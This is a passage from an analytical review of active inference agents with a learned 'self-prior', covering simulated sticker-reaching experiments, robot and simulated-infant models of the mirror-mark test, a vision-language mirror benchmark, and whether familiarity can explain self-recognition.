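In the actual experiment, the hand needs three steps to get from position 4 to position 1. On the way it passes over the arm, so the agent feels two touches at once, one from the sticker and one from the hand. It had never felt this during its random movements. If every observation with the hand away from the sticker has a probability of 0.001, the costs over four steps are:

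```
left, left, left, stay:    6.9 + 6.9 + 1.6 + 1.6 ≈ 17.0 nats
stay at position 4:        6.9 + 6.9 + 6.9 + 6.9 ≈ 27.6 nats
```

With these numbers, the agent would choose the direct route about 97% of the time, even though the first two steps are no more familiar than staying still. An agent that could plan only two steps ahead would see no difference between the sequences and start by moving at random. So the agent needs both a self-prior and a plan long enough to reach the familiar sensation.

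### Getting used to a sticker

Kim and colleagues next left the sticker at position 3 while the agent moved its hand at random for another 20,000 steps. Afterward, the agent no longer reached consistently for a sticker at position 3, but it still reached for one at position 1.

Simple counting gives much the same result. If the hand spends an equal share of both periods in each position, the agent will have felt the following:

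| Observation | Times felt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Touch at 3, hand at 3 | 6,000 | 0.20 |
| Touch at 3, hand at 4 | 4,000 | 0.13 |
| Touch at 1, hand at 1 | 2,000 | 0.07 |
| Touch at 1, hand at 4 | 0 | Close to 0 |

A hand on the sticker is now only 1.5 times as probable as a hand at position 4 when the sticker is at position 3, but it is still far more probable when the sticker is at position 1.

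The same counts imply that if the caregiver took the sticker away, the agent would tend to put its hand where the sticker used to be, because that would reproduce the touch it had become used to. A hand and a touch at position 3 would have a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for an untouched arm with the hand at position 4.

How quickly the agent gets used to a sticker depends on how fast the self-prior changes. Kim and colleagues kept this learning rate fixed. They suggest that a very high rate could make an agent overreact to minor changes, as in compulsive behavior, and that a very low rate could make it indifferent to new stimuli, as in apathy. But if a sticker stays in place, a high rate could instead make the agent stop reacting sooner. Suppose each update reduces every probability by a tenth and adds the total removed to the current observation. If the agent starts with the illustrative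 probabilities above and keeps its hand at position 4 for two steps, the probability of that observation rises from 0.001 to 0.19, while that of a hand on the sticker falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The sticker would become normal before the agent had much time to react. An agent with a low learning rate and a long history without stickers would keep reaching for much longer.

### A movable arm and a patch of skin

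The second experiment uses continuous movements and sensations. The agent has a fixed left arm and a right arm that can move at the shoulder and elbow, and its right hand can also move up and down by up to 20 mm. An 80 by 30 grid of touch values covers the left forearm. The hand produces a touch when it is within 10 mm of the surface, and the touch gets stronger as the hand gets closer. If the hand stays over a sticker for ten steps, the sticker comes off.

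This agent uses a recurrent world model to learn how its body works. The model is a neural network that summarizes past sensations and actions in a hidden state and predicts what will come next. Training it minimizes variational free energy. The agent can then imagine the next 15 steps without moving. It can't list every possible movement, so one network learns to choose actions and another learns to estimate the expected free energy that will follow.

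Counting doesn't work for the self-prior either, because the agent almost never has exactly the same continuous sensation twice. Kim and colleagues instead use a normalizing flow. This type of neural network starts with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and learns a reversible way to stretch and bend it until it fits the data. Because every step is reversible, the network can calculate the probability density of a sensation that it has never encountered. Kim and colleagues train it to minimize the average surprise of stored sensations:

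```
average of −ln p̃(o) over stored observations o
```

The agent collected and learned from 2,000 episodes. It moved at random in about half of them and followed its current policy in the rest. Half of the episodes had a sticker at a random place on the arm. The world model learned from all the episodes, but only about 5% of those in the self-prior's training data included a sticker.

When Kim and colleagues then attached a sticker, the agent moved its hand to it, kept touching it and eventually removed it, even when the hand started away from the arm. They ran 64 tests, with eight trained agents in eight environments each. Expected free energy fell when the hand reached the sticker and was lowest after the sticker came off. The main text presents the results as an average free energy curve and one run chosen because it showed the reaching clearly. It gives no success rate, so it is hard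 to judge how reliable the behavior is.

Kim and colleagues interpret the continued contact as a persistent motivation to reduce the mismatch. The removal adds less evidence than it seems, because the sticker comes off automatically after ten steps of contact. An agent that was only trying to keep the sticker covered would also remove it. Still, removal benefits this agent, because it can then move its hand anywhere on its bare arm and feel only familiar sensations. The world model could have learned to predict this.

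The 5% figure matters more. Kim and colleagues chose it on the reasonable assumption that infants don't usually have stickers on their bodies. But this agent had a sticker on its arm in half of its episodes, so its self-prior reflected experience that the researchers had selected.

The five-position world shows how much this selection could matter. If a sticker is present 5% of the time, equally often at each of the three sensors, the odds favor a hand on a sticker at position 1 over a hand at position 4 by 58 to 1. If a sticker is present half the time, the odds fall to 4 to 1. The numbers would differ for the continuous arm, where a sticker can be in many more places. But the researchers partly set how strong the agent's preference was when they chose the data, so this experiment is weaker evidence that an agent can form its own goals than the simpler experiment is.

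### Why Kim and colleagues call the drive intrinsic

Kim and colleagues describe the self-prior as a form of internal, homeostatic and intrinsic motivation, terms they take from the robotics researchers Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan.

A motivation can be internal without being intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give the example of a child who does homework to get a dream job later. The motivation is internal because it comes from the child and not from a parent's threat of punishment, but it is extrinsic because the homework is a means to the job. A child who does the homework for fun is intrinsically motivated.

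Kim and colleagues apply the distinction by asking who sets the standard the agent tries to meet. The score in a video game is external and extrinsic. A robot that keeps its battery at 50% measures its own charge, but a designer chose the level, so its motivation is internal and extrinsic. An agent with a self-prior compares its sensations with a standard it has learned, so its motivation is internal and intrinsic.

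Oudeyer and Kaplan instead define motivation as intrinsic when it depends on comparing information regardless of what the information means. A search for surprising situations of any kind is intrinsic, but a search for water isn't, because it matters that the substance is water. The self-prior mostly fits this definition too, since it treats every sensation as a set of numbers with some probability. But someone has to sort sensations into oE and oI, which requires knowing which ones matter for survival.

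A homeostatic motivation makes a system return to equilibrium after a disturbance, while a heterostatic one pushes it out of equilibrium. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* classes curiosity as heterostatic. The self-prior is homeostatic because the agent acts to restore its usual sensations. Psychologists generally use "intrinsic motivation" for drives that make organisms explore. Oudeyer and Kaplan acknowledge that a drive toward the familiar typically won't do this, but they still think it is sound to call such a drive intrinsic.

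### How the self-prior differs from curiosity

Curiosity can mean seeking novelty or seeking information, and neither would produce reaching in the five-position world. Oudeyer and Kaplan define a novelty reward that rises as an event's probability falls, and an information reward equal to the drop in uncertainty after the event. With the illustrative probabilities above, the rewards are:

| What the agent seeks | Reward | Hand at 4 | Hand on the sticker at 1 |
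|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 − p | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| Information | Drop in uncertainty | 0 | 0 |
| Familiarity (self-prior) | ln p | −6.9 | −1.6 |

The novelty seeker gets more reward for keeping its hand off the sticker. The information seeker is indifferent because it already knows how its world works. Kim and colleagues emphasize this result because it shows that a self-prior can produce goal-directed behavior when there is nothing left to learn. They also argue that curiosity fades once an agent resolves its uncertainty, whereas a self-prior drives action for as long as the mismatch lasts.

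The comparison is less clear for a real infant, who can learn about a sticker's edges and texture by touching it, so curiosity would also predict reaching. An experiment could separate the explanations by letting some infants play with a sticker on a table until they lose interest, then putting the same sticker on their arm. Curiosity predicts that they would reach for it less than infants who had never seen it, because they would have less to learn from it. The self-prior predicts little difference, because a sticker on the arm would be an unusual sensation for both groups.

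### Earlier agents that learned their preferences

Some active inference agents learned their own preferences before Kim and colleagues' work. *Active inference* (2019) describes an agent that starts with no preference among outcomes, counts how often it experiences each one, and comes to prefer those it has experienced most. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended this approach to agents that learn from images. Kim and colleagues call that work the closest to their own.

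Sajid and colleagues first trained a world model and froze it. The agent then moved around a simulated environment. After each episode, it updated its preferences, either for the hidden states it had inferred or for a signal that identified the type of tile it was on. The update added a fixed amount for each state or signal the agent had encountered.

In a grid of tiles, the behavior of agents that learned preferences for states depended on how often the map changed. They moved around a small area if the map stayed the same and explored most when it changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went straight to one of two preferred locations and ignored the changes. In a three-dimensional room with changing floor tiles, agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

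The self-prior in the five-position world uses nearly the same method, since it also records how often the agent has had each observation. Sajid and colleagues' formula already includes expected information gain alongside the learned preferences, although Kim and colleagues say that earlier models of this kind focus on a single intrinsic motivation and have yet to combine it with extrinsic ones. Kim and colleagues' own experiments also leave out fixed preferences. Their clearest addition is to apply learned preferences to touch and posture together, which turns a general attraction to the familiar into reaching for a particular place on the body.

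The experiments also differ in how the agent gets its experience. Sajid and colleagues' agents acted on their preferences while forming them, so they kept returning to the same places and came to prefer them more. In the five-position world, the agent formed its self-prior during 10,000 steps of random movement, which gave every hand position a similar probability. If it had acted on its self-prior from the start, it might have come to favor a position it happened to visit often early on. Infants don't have such a long period of random movement before they start to act on their preferences, so a more realistic experiment would need to show that the self-prior doesn't narrow to a few favored positions.

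*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), a reinforcement learning method, uses nearly the same reward as the self-prior. The agent estimates a distribution p(s) over the states it has visited in the current episode and gets a reward of ln p(s) for each new state. Without any reward for the tasks, agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, avoid fireballs in the game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling.

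Berseth and colleagues argue that this reward leads to useful behavior in unstable environments, where disruptions occur whatever the agent does. In a stable one, the agent may find a trivial way to keep its sensations predictable. The self-prior also seems to need disruption to produce useful behavior. With no sticker, the agent in the five-position world has no reason to do anything in particular, and the caregiver provides the disturbance that makes it act.

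A SMiRL agent can also take into account that its actions will change what is familiar. For example, a robot might tolerate the unfamiliarity of building a shelter because life inside will soon become predictable. The agent in the five-position world plans with its current self-prior, so it can't anticipate that it will get used to a sticker if it waits.

Active inference can accommodate all of these drives. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) separates the framework's method of inference from the objective that guides action, so researchers can replace one objective with another. The preference for familiar sensations is therefore an assumption that Kim and colleagues add to active inference, and the reaching experiments show what follows from it.

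### Simplifications and a separate learning process

Kim and colleagues present their experiments as a demonstration under minimal conditions and acknowledge several simplifications. The continuous arm can move in only three ways, far fewer than an infant's body can. The agent removes the sticker by keeping its hand in place, without having to grasp or pull. It also has no hunger, tiredness or other needs that could compete with its preference for familiar sensations. Kim and colleagues expect the same method to work for other senses, and a later model extends it to a mark that the agent sees in a mirror.

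The continuous experiment can't reproduce how the simpler agent got used to its sticker. The self-prior in this experiment learns from stored experience in no particular order, so what it learns doesn't reflect how long a sticker has been there. Kim and colleagues therefore fixed the proportion of episodes with stickers. They say that modeling how an infant's preferences change over time would require learning that takes the order of events into account.

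They also acknowledge that the agent learns its self-prior separately from the rest of its model. It uses the self-prior to calculate expected free energy, but minimizing variational free energy trains only the world model. The agent trains the self-prior by minimizing the average surprise of stored sensations.

This separation may be necessary for the agent to reach at all. Once the agent has felt a new sticker at position 1 for a few steps, a good world model predicts that the touch will continue, and the sensation stops being surprising. The touch remains unusual under the self-prior, which reflects the agent's long-term average and not what has just happened. If the agent used its world model's predictions as its preferences, it would have no reason to move.

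Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to fit the self-prior into a larger theory. In a hierarchical model, a higher level could slowly learn what the lower level usually senses and pass this down as a preference. Both levels could then minimize free energy over different timescales. Or the brain could learn the self-prior separately, in a memory system such as the hippocampus. The free energy principle might then describe how the agent perceives and plans, but something else would have to explain how it learns what is normal for its body.

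## Computational models of the mirror-mark test

A child in the mirror-mark test can't feel the rouge and sees it only in the mirror, whereas the agents in the reaching experiments could feel the sticker on their arm. A preference for familiar sensations could make the child want the mark gone, but the child would still have to connect the reflection with their own body and find the right place on it. Anyone who builds a machine to take the test has to decide which of these problems to leave to the machine. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), researchers who have tried the test on robots have typically simplified it.

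### What a system has to do

Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, describe the test as a process with three main stages: recognizing oneself, detecting the mark and reaching for it. With the abilities these stages depend on, a system has to:

1. see the reflection
2. relate it to its own body
3. notice the mark
4. work out where on its body the mark is
5. reach for that place
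6. be motivated to do so

In the second step, a subject can use either how the reflection looks or how it moves. Movement may be the easier cue because it works from any angle, in any clothes, and even for a subject that has never seen its own face. Lanillos and colleagues' robot relied on movement.

In 1993, Robert Mitchell proposed two theories of what else this step requires. In the first, subjects will probably recognize themselves if they can match how a posture feels to how it looks and understand that mirrors reflect what is in front of them. In the second, a chimpanzee that sees its hand in the mirror, and knows that the hand is attached to its body, can deduce that the rest of the reflection is its body too. Mitchell thought the abilities behind this deduction were necessary and sufficient for self-recognition. They include a full understanding that objects continue to exist out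 of sight, which Hoffmann and colleagues left out of their own model because it would be so hard to build. *Predictive Processing Interpretation of the Mirror Test* instead proposes a "reflection prediction", which might also help explain how people imitate others.

The mark is hard to locate because it appears to be behind the mirror. If a child sits 40 cm from the glass, the mark appears to be 80 cm away. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that infants understand mirrors well enough to calculate its true position. They think it more likely that infants notice where the mark is relative to the nose or mouth, then locate that place on their own face much as they would locate a touch.

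A child could also touch the mark without the second step, by mistaking the reflection for another child with a dirty face and checking their own. Hoffmann and colleagues say this shouldn't count as a pass. They suggest recording whether children touch the wrong side of their face, which could help identify such cases. A mark on a child's right cheek appears on the right side of the mirror, where a playmate facing them would have their left cheek. A child who mistook the reflection for a playmate might therefore check their own left cheek.

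The way children reach for the mark could be evidence about the mechanism. Asai, Ban and Mugitani describe the reach as visually guided, but Hoffmann and colleagues consider this an open question, because infants reaching for ordinary objects tend to watch the target, not their hand. If the mark produces a visual error that drives the arm directly, as active inference suggests, children should steer their hand by watching it in the mirror, which eye tracking could test.

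A subject's motivation to touch the mark depends on more than the mark itself. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (Bauermeister and Lanillos, 2022) cites an experiment in which infants who had already passed the test were less inclined to touch the mark if people around them had one too. Researchers can motivate subjects with rewards, but the subjects may then learn to touch the mark without recognizing themselves.

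### A robot with a model of its own face

Hoffmann and colleagues concentrated on the third step. They used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and assumed that it had already identified the reflection as its own.

The robot learned what its face looked like in the mirror. The researchers compared two neural networks, one that compressed and reconstructed each image and one that predicted the image from the angles of the robot's head. They trained and tested both on 1,300 simulated reflections, with the head turned or tilted by up to 5 degrees. The networks were about equally accurate, but only the second explicitly linked the robot's appearance to its posture, and the researchers used this one on the real robots.

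A mark makes the image differ from the prediction, but so do reflections in the eyes and errors at the edge of the face. For each pixel, the researchers therefore measured how large the prediction error usually was and how much it varied:

```
salience = (|seen − predicted| − usual error) / variance of the error
```

This is precision weighting applied to a picture. As an invented example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a mark on the cheek and a reflection in the eye each increase the error by 0.10 above its usual level. If the error normally has a standard deviation of 0.01 on the cheek and 0.05 in the eye, the salience is:

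```
mark on the cheek:       0.10 / 0.01²  = 1,000
reflection in the eye:   0.10 / 0.05²  = 40
```

The mark is then 25 times as salient. When Hoffmann and colleagues left out the variance, many parts of the face became salient and the robot could no longer pick out the mark properly. With the weighting, however, a mark over the eye would get a salience of only 40, and the robot might miss it.

The researchers scored detection by the share of the detected area that lay on the mark, which doesn't penalize a detector for finding only part of the mark. The simulated marks were 14 by 14 pixels (196 in total), and the program accepted regions as small as 30 pixels, so it could score perfectly after finding less than a sixth of a mark. The researchers also put a mark on every test image, so the score doesn't measure how often the robot would detect a mark on a clean face.

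To teach the robot to reach, the researchers moved its arm and head by hand until it was touching, or nearly touching, marks in different places. A third network learned which five joint angles went with each position of the mark in the image. Because the robot learned this without working out where the mark was on its face, moving the mirror would probably have made it miss.

The Nao robot reached for sticky notes of various colors and sizes on its face. A second Nao that looked very different did the same after new training. Hoffmann and colleagues show examples of successful reaches but don't give a success rate. They acknowledge that they engineered the reaching and assumed that an unfamiliar patch is a reason to reach.

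The robot therefore learned to notice the mark and to link its position to a reach, while the researchers supplied self-recognition and motivation. The robot had no way to check whether the face it saw was its own. If it had seen an identical Nao through a window, with a note on that robot's face and its head at the same angle, it would presumably have reached for its own face.

This robot also bypassed the problem of locating a face it cannot see. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an earlier robot that addressed this problem through movement and touch. Fuke, Ogino and Asada had that robot learn how its joint movements shifted its hand in the camera image. The robot could then estimate the hand's position after the hand left the camera's view, and when the hand touched the face, the robot matched the touch to that position. Combining the two methods would give a robot a learned model of its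 face's appearance and location.

### An agent that avoids the mirror

Bauermeister and Lanillos modeled a different part of children's behavior, the embarrassment or puzzlement that many show at the mirror. A simulated agent chooses whether to look at a mirror, a wall or a video of someone else's face, and each face can be happy, neutral or sad. The model does not include a mark or reaching.

The agent is a two-level hierarchical active inference model. The lower level tracks the facial expressions of the agent and the other person. The upper level changes more slowly and tracks the agent's mood and valence, which is how good or bad its situation feels. In this model, valence reflects the agent's confidence in its plans. It rises when actions lead to the expected and preferred results and falls when they don't.

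Bauermeister and Lanillos ran the model for eight trials in each of two conditions. In both, the agent started sad and believed it was sad, but the conditions differed in how strongly this belief affected the lower level.

When the link was weak, the agent first watched the video and became less certain about its own expression. It then went to the mirror, and its valence dropped when it unexpectedly saw itself frowning. It returned to the video, its mood improved, and it spent the remaining trials smiling at itself. When the link was strong, the agent expected to see a frown and stayed away from the mirror until the fifth trial instead of the third. It had the same unpleasant experience when it looked. Back at the video, it failed to notice that its mood had improved.

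The avoidance follows from the agent's preferences. Bauermeister and Lanillos gave happy and neutral faces a value of 3 nats, which makes seeing one about 20 times as probable under the preferred prior as seeing a frown. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it is frowning, and that the video has an even chance of showing a happy or neutral face. Leaving information gain aside, the expected values are:

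```
mirror:  0.1 × 3 = 0.3 nats
video:   0.5 × 3 = 1.5 nats
```

The agent chooses the video over the mirror until it becomes less certain that it is frowning. Bauermeister and Lanillos describe this as the agent's preference for seeing itself happy or neutral, but in the settings they list, the preference seems to apply to any face the agent sees, including the one in the video. An agent that simply liked cheerful faces would also avoid the mirror.

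The researchers also built in self-recognition. When the agent goes to the mirror, its attention automatically turns to itself, and it interprets the face it sees as its own. They set the agent to become happy when its valence rises above 70% and sad when it falls below 30%, so its happiness at the end of the first condition depends partly on these thresholds. They describe these choices as arbitrary and their conclusions about avoidance as speculative.

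The model attributes the unpleasant feeling to learning something about oneself that changes what one should do, not to sadness itself. Bauermeister and Lanillos suggest that a child who has been treating the reflection as a playmate might feel this way on discovering that the game no longer makes sense. If so, the reaction should fade as the child gets used to mirrors, whereas embarrassment about how one looks to other people should last longer.

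### A self-prior for faces

Neither of these models learns both the connection between the reflection and the body and a reason to remove the mark. In *Active Inference with a Self-Prior in the Mirror-Mark Task*, Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2026) try to get both from a self-prior. They placed a sticker on the face of a simulated infant that could see it only in a mirror. The infant had vision and proprioception but no sense of touch, and it received no reward and no instruction to remove the sticker. It found and removed the sticker in about 70% of cases.

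In Kim and colleagues' reaching study, the self-prior covered touch and posture. In the mirror study, a Transformer neural network learns the self-prior for combinations of sights and postures. A sticker makes the simulated infant's view of its own face unfamiliar, and the infant chooses actions that it expects to make its sensations familiar again.

| Step | Hoffmann's robot | Valence agent | Self-prior infant |
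|---|---|---|---|
| See the reflection | Researchers place it at a mirror | Chooses whether to look | Uses simulated vision |
| Relate it to its body | Built in | Built in | Learns links between sight and posture |
| Notice the mark | Learned | No mark | Learned |
| Locate the mark | Bypassed | No mark | Abstract gives no details |
| Reach | Learned from guided examples | No reaching | Active inference selects the actions |
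| Be motivated | Built in | Built-in preference for happy or neutral faces | Built-in preference for the familiar, with learned content |

To check what the self-prior had learned, the researchers gave it one sense and had it generate the other. For example, suppose an infant raises its left hand half the time and its right hand the other half, and sees the matching hand go up in the mirror 90% of the time. A density that has learned the two senses together gives:

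```
p(see left | feel left) = p(see left, feel left) / p(feel left)
                        = 0.45 / 0.50
                        = 0.9
```

A density that had learned each sense separately would give 0.5, and the images it generated would match the infant's posture only by chance. The researchers found that their self-prior, which they describe as a probabilistic body schema, had learned links between vision and posture. This goes further than Hoffmann and colleagues' robot, whose designers assumed that it could recognize itself. But an infant that had always faced a perfectly synchronized imitator would have learned the same links.

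Expected free energy fell significantly after the infant removed the sticker. Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi take this as confirmation that the self-prior gives the infant an internal criterion for telling self from non-self. The fall shows that the infant's sensations became more familiar without the sticker. But removing an unfamiliar sticker from a wall in the infant's view could also cause a fall, even though the wall isn't part of the infant. A comparison with a sticker on another infant's face would test the distinction more directly.

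The 70% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the sticker would come off by chance. It would be strong evidence that the infant was acting on what it saw if random arm movements removed the sticker in 5% of cases, but weak evidence if they removed it in 60%. The abstract doesn't give a chance rate or the number of trials, and it doesn't explain the failures. The infant might have missed the sticker, reached for the wrong place or preferred to do something else.

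The abstract also leaves out several other details that affect how much the infant had to learn. If touching the sticker was enough to remove it, the infant didn't need to learn to grasp or peel. If it had often practiced removing stickers, it might have learned what to do without working out where on its face the mark was. If it could turn its head, looking away from the mirror would have removed the unfamiliar sight with less effort than removing the sticker, unless looking away was itself unfamiliar.

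The simulation suggests that a system can learn to remove a mark from its face using only vision and proprioception, without touch. Touch may therefore not be essential to this learning in children, even if it speeds it up, as Chinn and Lockman's team believe. This conclusion depends on how precisely the simulated infant could sense its joints, since precise joint signals could make up for the missing touch.

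PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *AI model exhibits self-awareness via active inference and self-prior*, describes the result as a demonstration of self-awareness. Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi themselves claim only to have explained the key behavior in the mirror test, and they suggest the free energy principle as a unifying hypothesis for research on how self-awareness begins.

### Checking whether the mirror matters

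*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that shows how researchers could test whether a simulated agent uses its reflection. Eight vision-language models, which process both images and text, each controlled a body in a simulated room. The agent couldn't see its own color directly, so it had to find a mirror, work out its color and go to the matching cube.

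Other versions of the test had no mirror, included a false statement about the agent's color, or put up to six other agents in the room. Without the mirror, an agent has no evidence about its color, so if it still does better than chance, it must be using some other cue.

With the mirror in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90% of episodes and Ministral 3 14B in 10%. Gemma 4 26B looked at the mirror in every episode but chose correctly in only 57%, so these agents, too, can see the reflection without using it. The models' statements about themselves were also poor evidence of recognition. In 62% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a color for itself before it had seen the mirror. The reported margins of error imply only about 21 episodes per model, so small differences between models mean little.

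These agents didn't have to find a mark or reach for their own bodies, and their motivation came from their instructions. But the same controls would work for the simulated infant. If it removed the sticker almost as often with the mirror covered, the reflection couldn't explain its success. Researchers could also leave the mirror uncovered and delay the image by half a second. An infant that relied on matching what it saw to its posture should do worse while moving, whereas one that had only learned to reach whenever it saw a marked face should do about as well as before.

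## What the self-prior can and cannot explain

Covering the mirror could show whether the simulated infant relies on its reflection, and delaying the image could show whether it relies on how the reflection moves. Neither test could show that the infant recognizes itself, because it might remove a sticker just because something in view looks unfamiliar. Whether the model explains self-recognition or only a reaction to unfamiliar sights depends on what the self-prior, a probability density learned from past sensations, can represent.

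### What one density provides

The argument for the self-prior is that one learned density does what other models need several parts to do. Hoffmann and colleagues gave their robot one network to predict its face, another to guide its reach, and a built-in assumption that an unfamiliar patch is worth touching. The self-prior records how an agent's body usually feels or looks, and this record serves as the norm for that body. The same density gives the agent a reason to act, because departures from the norm raise its expected free energy. It also links touch or sight with posture by covering them jointly. Nobody rewards the agent for removing the mark or tells it that a body should be bare.

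The self-prior can also explain why individuals differ. Kim and colleagues point out that agents with the same structure will behave differently if they have had different experiences. They cite a study in which preterm infants nested inside a boundary made fewer unstable stretching movements and kept a more stable curled-up posture. They suggest that these infants had learned in the womb to expect a curled-up body with something pressing around it. A model with only fixed preferences would need a separate preference for being curled up to explain this behavior. But a boundary also makes it physically harder to stretch, which may explain part of the result without any learned expectation.

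### Two arguments

The simulations are relevant to two arguments that are easy to run together. One explains why an agent would reach for a mark:

1. The agent learns which sensations usually occur together, including those from its own body.
2. A mark produces a combination that is improbable under what the agent has learned.
3. The agent acts to make its sensations more probable.
4. It can work out that touching or removing the mark will do this.
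5. It therefore reaches for the mark.

This argument holds up well for the simulated agents. The simulations support all of its premises except the preference for probable sensations, which the researchers built into the agents, so it remains open whether infants have that preference.

Kim and colleagues compare their setup to an experiment in which researchers placed a silent toy on a blind infant's body to study reaching. A similar experiment could test for the preference in infants by using an object that some of them had already worn for weeks. If the preference exists, those infants should reach for the object less than the others do.

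The other argument goes from the behavior to self-awareness:

1. The agent removes a mark from its own body.
2. It does so because its body differs from how that body usually is.
3. To detect such a difference, an agent must represent the body as its own.
4. An agent that represents a body as its own is self-aware.
5. The agent is therefore self-aware.

Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi don't draw this conclusion from their mirror study, which supports only the claim that the infant removes the mark.

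The claim that the infant acts because *its body* differs from usual is ambiguous. It could be an observer's description of where the difference is, or a description of how the infant represents the difference. A smoke alarm detects unusual air in its own kitchen without representing the kitchen as its own. The simulations show only that the infant responds to a difference on its body, but the argument works only if the infant also represents it as such.

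Even with that representation, a robot would be self-aware only in a thin sense. If it keeps track of which arm its motors move, it represents the arm as its own in a way, but it can't think about what kind of robot it is.

### Familiar is not the same as mine

The "self" in "self-prior" means that the density summarizes the agent's own experience. That experience can be of anything, so the density can cover a kitchen as easily as an arm.

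Kim and colleagues accept this. They expect that a self-prior for vision would make an agent reach for rarely seen objects outside its body. They also suggest that it could explain why infants help adults. In one experiment, infants opened a closet door when an adult was struggling to put a magazine inside. An infant who has often seen adults open closets and put magazines away might open the door to restore the usual sequence of events.

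The self-prior's breadth is an advantage in a theory of motivation. But if the same mechanism explains both why infants peel stickers off their arms and why they open closets for other people, it can't be how infants know that the arm is theirs and the closet isn't. The explanation of helping has another problem, because the infant could also get rid of the unfamiliar sight by looking away.

The blogger Pascal (2026), in *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?*, argues that the mirror test measures "anomaly detection against an internal baseline". The post's main example is Alexandra Horowitz's smell-based version of the test for dogs. The dogs showed little interest in their own scent but spent a long time investigating it when aniseed oil was added. Pascal interprets this as the dog registering its scent as "mine, but *wrong*". The result would also fit a dog noticing that a familiar scent had changed,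 without recognizing the scent as its own. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether dogs react the same way to aniseed on the scent of a dog they live with.

Five everyday cases show how far familiarity and selfhood can come apart.

| Case | Unfamiliar? | Part of oneself? | What a preference for the familiar favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair out of place in a familiar room | Yes | No | Putting the chair back |
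| A mark on a parent's face | Yes | No | Wiping the parent's face |
| A permanent scar | Only at first | Yes, from the start | Trying to remove it, then wanting to keep it |
| A new haircut | Yes | Yes | Undoing it, or never getting it |
| An identical twin | No | No | Leaving the twin alone unless the twin has a mark |

The parent's face is an especially hard case to explain, because infants see their parents more often than they see themselves. Suppose an infant has seen a parent's clean face 10,000 times and its own 500 times, and has never seen a mark on either. If it learns by counting and starts every count at one, wiping the parent's face would lower its surprise by ln 10,001 ≈ 9.2 nats, and wiping its own would lower it by ln 501 ≈ 6.2 nats. The self-prior would therefore give it a stronger reason to clean the parent's face than its own. The infant might still reach for the right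 face each time, but only because its world model predicts which movement will remove which mark, so the knowledge of where its own face is would be in the world model rather than the self-prior.

The self-prior correctly predicts that people get used to scars, just as the agent in the five-position world stopped reaching for a sticker that had been there for 20,000 steps. But a scar is someone's own from the first day, before it is familiar, and they may still want it gone after ten years. The haircut is harder to explain, because people pay for a look they have never had. Another motive, such as wanting to please someone, would have to outweigh the preference for the familiar.

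### Could posture mark out the body?

A defender of the self-prior could reply that these cases ignore posture. The mirror infant's density covers sight and posture together, and only the infant's own body changes appearance when the infant moves, which would distinguish the infant from its twin.

The information is indeed in the density, but the self-prior doesn't use it in the right way. Take the earlier example of an infant that raises each hand half the time and sees the matching hand go up in the mirror 90% of the time. Suppose a parent in the room also raises one hand or the other, with no connection to what the infant does, and a lamp is always lit. When the infant raises its left hand, it might see its own left hand, the parent's left hand or the lamp:

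```
                          surprise                 link with posture
                          −ln p(sight, posture)    ln [ p(sight, posture) / (p(sight) × p(posture)) ]

own hand in the mirror    −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80          ln (0.45 / 0.25) ≈ 0.59
parent's hand             −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39          ln (0.25 / 0.25) = 0
lamp                      −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69          ln (0.50 / 0.50) = 0
```

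When familiarity is measured by surprise, the lamp is more familiar than the infant's own reflection. Only a measure of the link with posture identifies the infant's hand. MARTI-5 used a similar measure to find its paddle.

An agent could calculate the link from the density it has already learned, so getting from "familiar" to "mine" may take fairly little extra computation. But the agent would then use a second quantity to recognize itself, while the self-prior supplied the motive. That would weaken the claim that a single learned quantity is enough.

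### What else is missing

The density does not represent who caused a sensation. In the five-position world, the agent would have the same observation whether a caregiver placed its hand on the sticker or it moved the hand itself. The agent could compare what it did with what it felt, much as Lanillos and colleagues' robot compared its movements with what it saw, but it would do this with its world model, which includes actions, rather than with the self-prior.

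The self-prior also leaves out any representation of the agent's point of view as one among several. All of the agent's sensations come from its own sensors, and it has no representation that someone across the room sees its face directly.

The self-prior also leaves out feeling, since a drop of several nats when the sticker comes off isn't relief. Bauermeister and Lanillos gave their mirror agent a variable for how good or bad its situation was. The self-prior agent could have a similar variable that rises as expected free energy falls, and it might then avoid places where stickers tend to appear. This would make its behavior more like a child's but wouldn't show whether it felt anything.

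An infant could learn that a certain arm movement makes an odd patch disappear from a familiar picture without knowing that the picture is its own reflection. Someone who knows that they are looking at themselves can use what they see in other situations. For example, if they see in a shop window that they are wearing a tall hat, they can duck at the next low doorway. Nobody has reported testing the self-prior infant for this ability.

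The self-prior explains social self-consciousness least well. In one experiment, infants were less inclined to touch a mark on their own face when people around them had one too. The self-prior could explain this only if it pooled other people's faces with the infant's own, so that marked faces became more familiar, but a model of the self should keep them separate. Toddlers also put stickers on themselves for fun, which the self-prior's preference for the usual bare arm should discourage.

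### Could the proposed extensions help?

Kim and colleagues propose several ways to extend the model, and some of them could close some of these gaps.

In the hierarchical version, where a higher level supplies the self-prior, one variable at that level might come to represent whatever changes in appearance when the agent moves, because a single cause would explain many related sensations. This would be a step from recognizing something as familiar to recognizing it as one's own. The proposal doesn't guarantee this, since the higher level could just as well learn to distinguish the kitchen from the bedroom. To test it, researchers would have to find the variable, change it, and check whether the agent stopped using the reflection as a guide to its own face.

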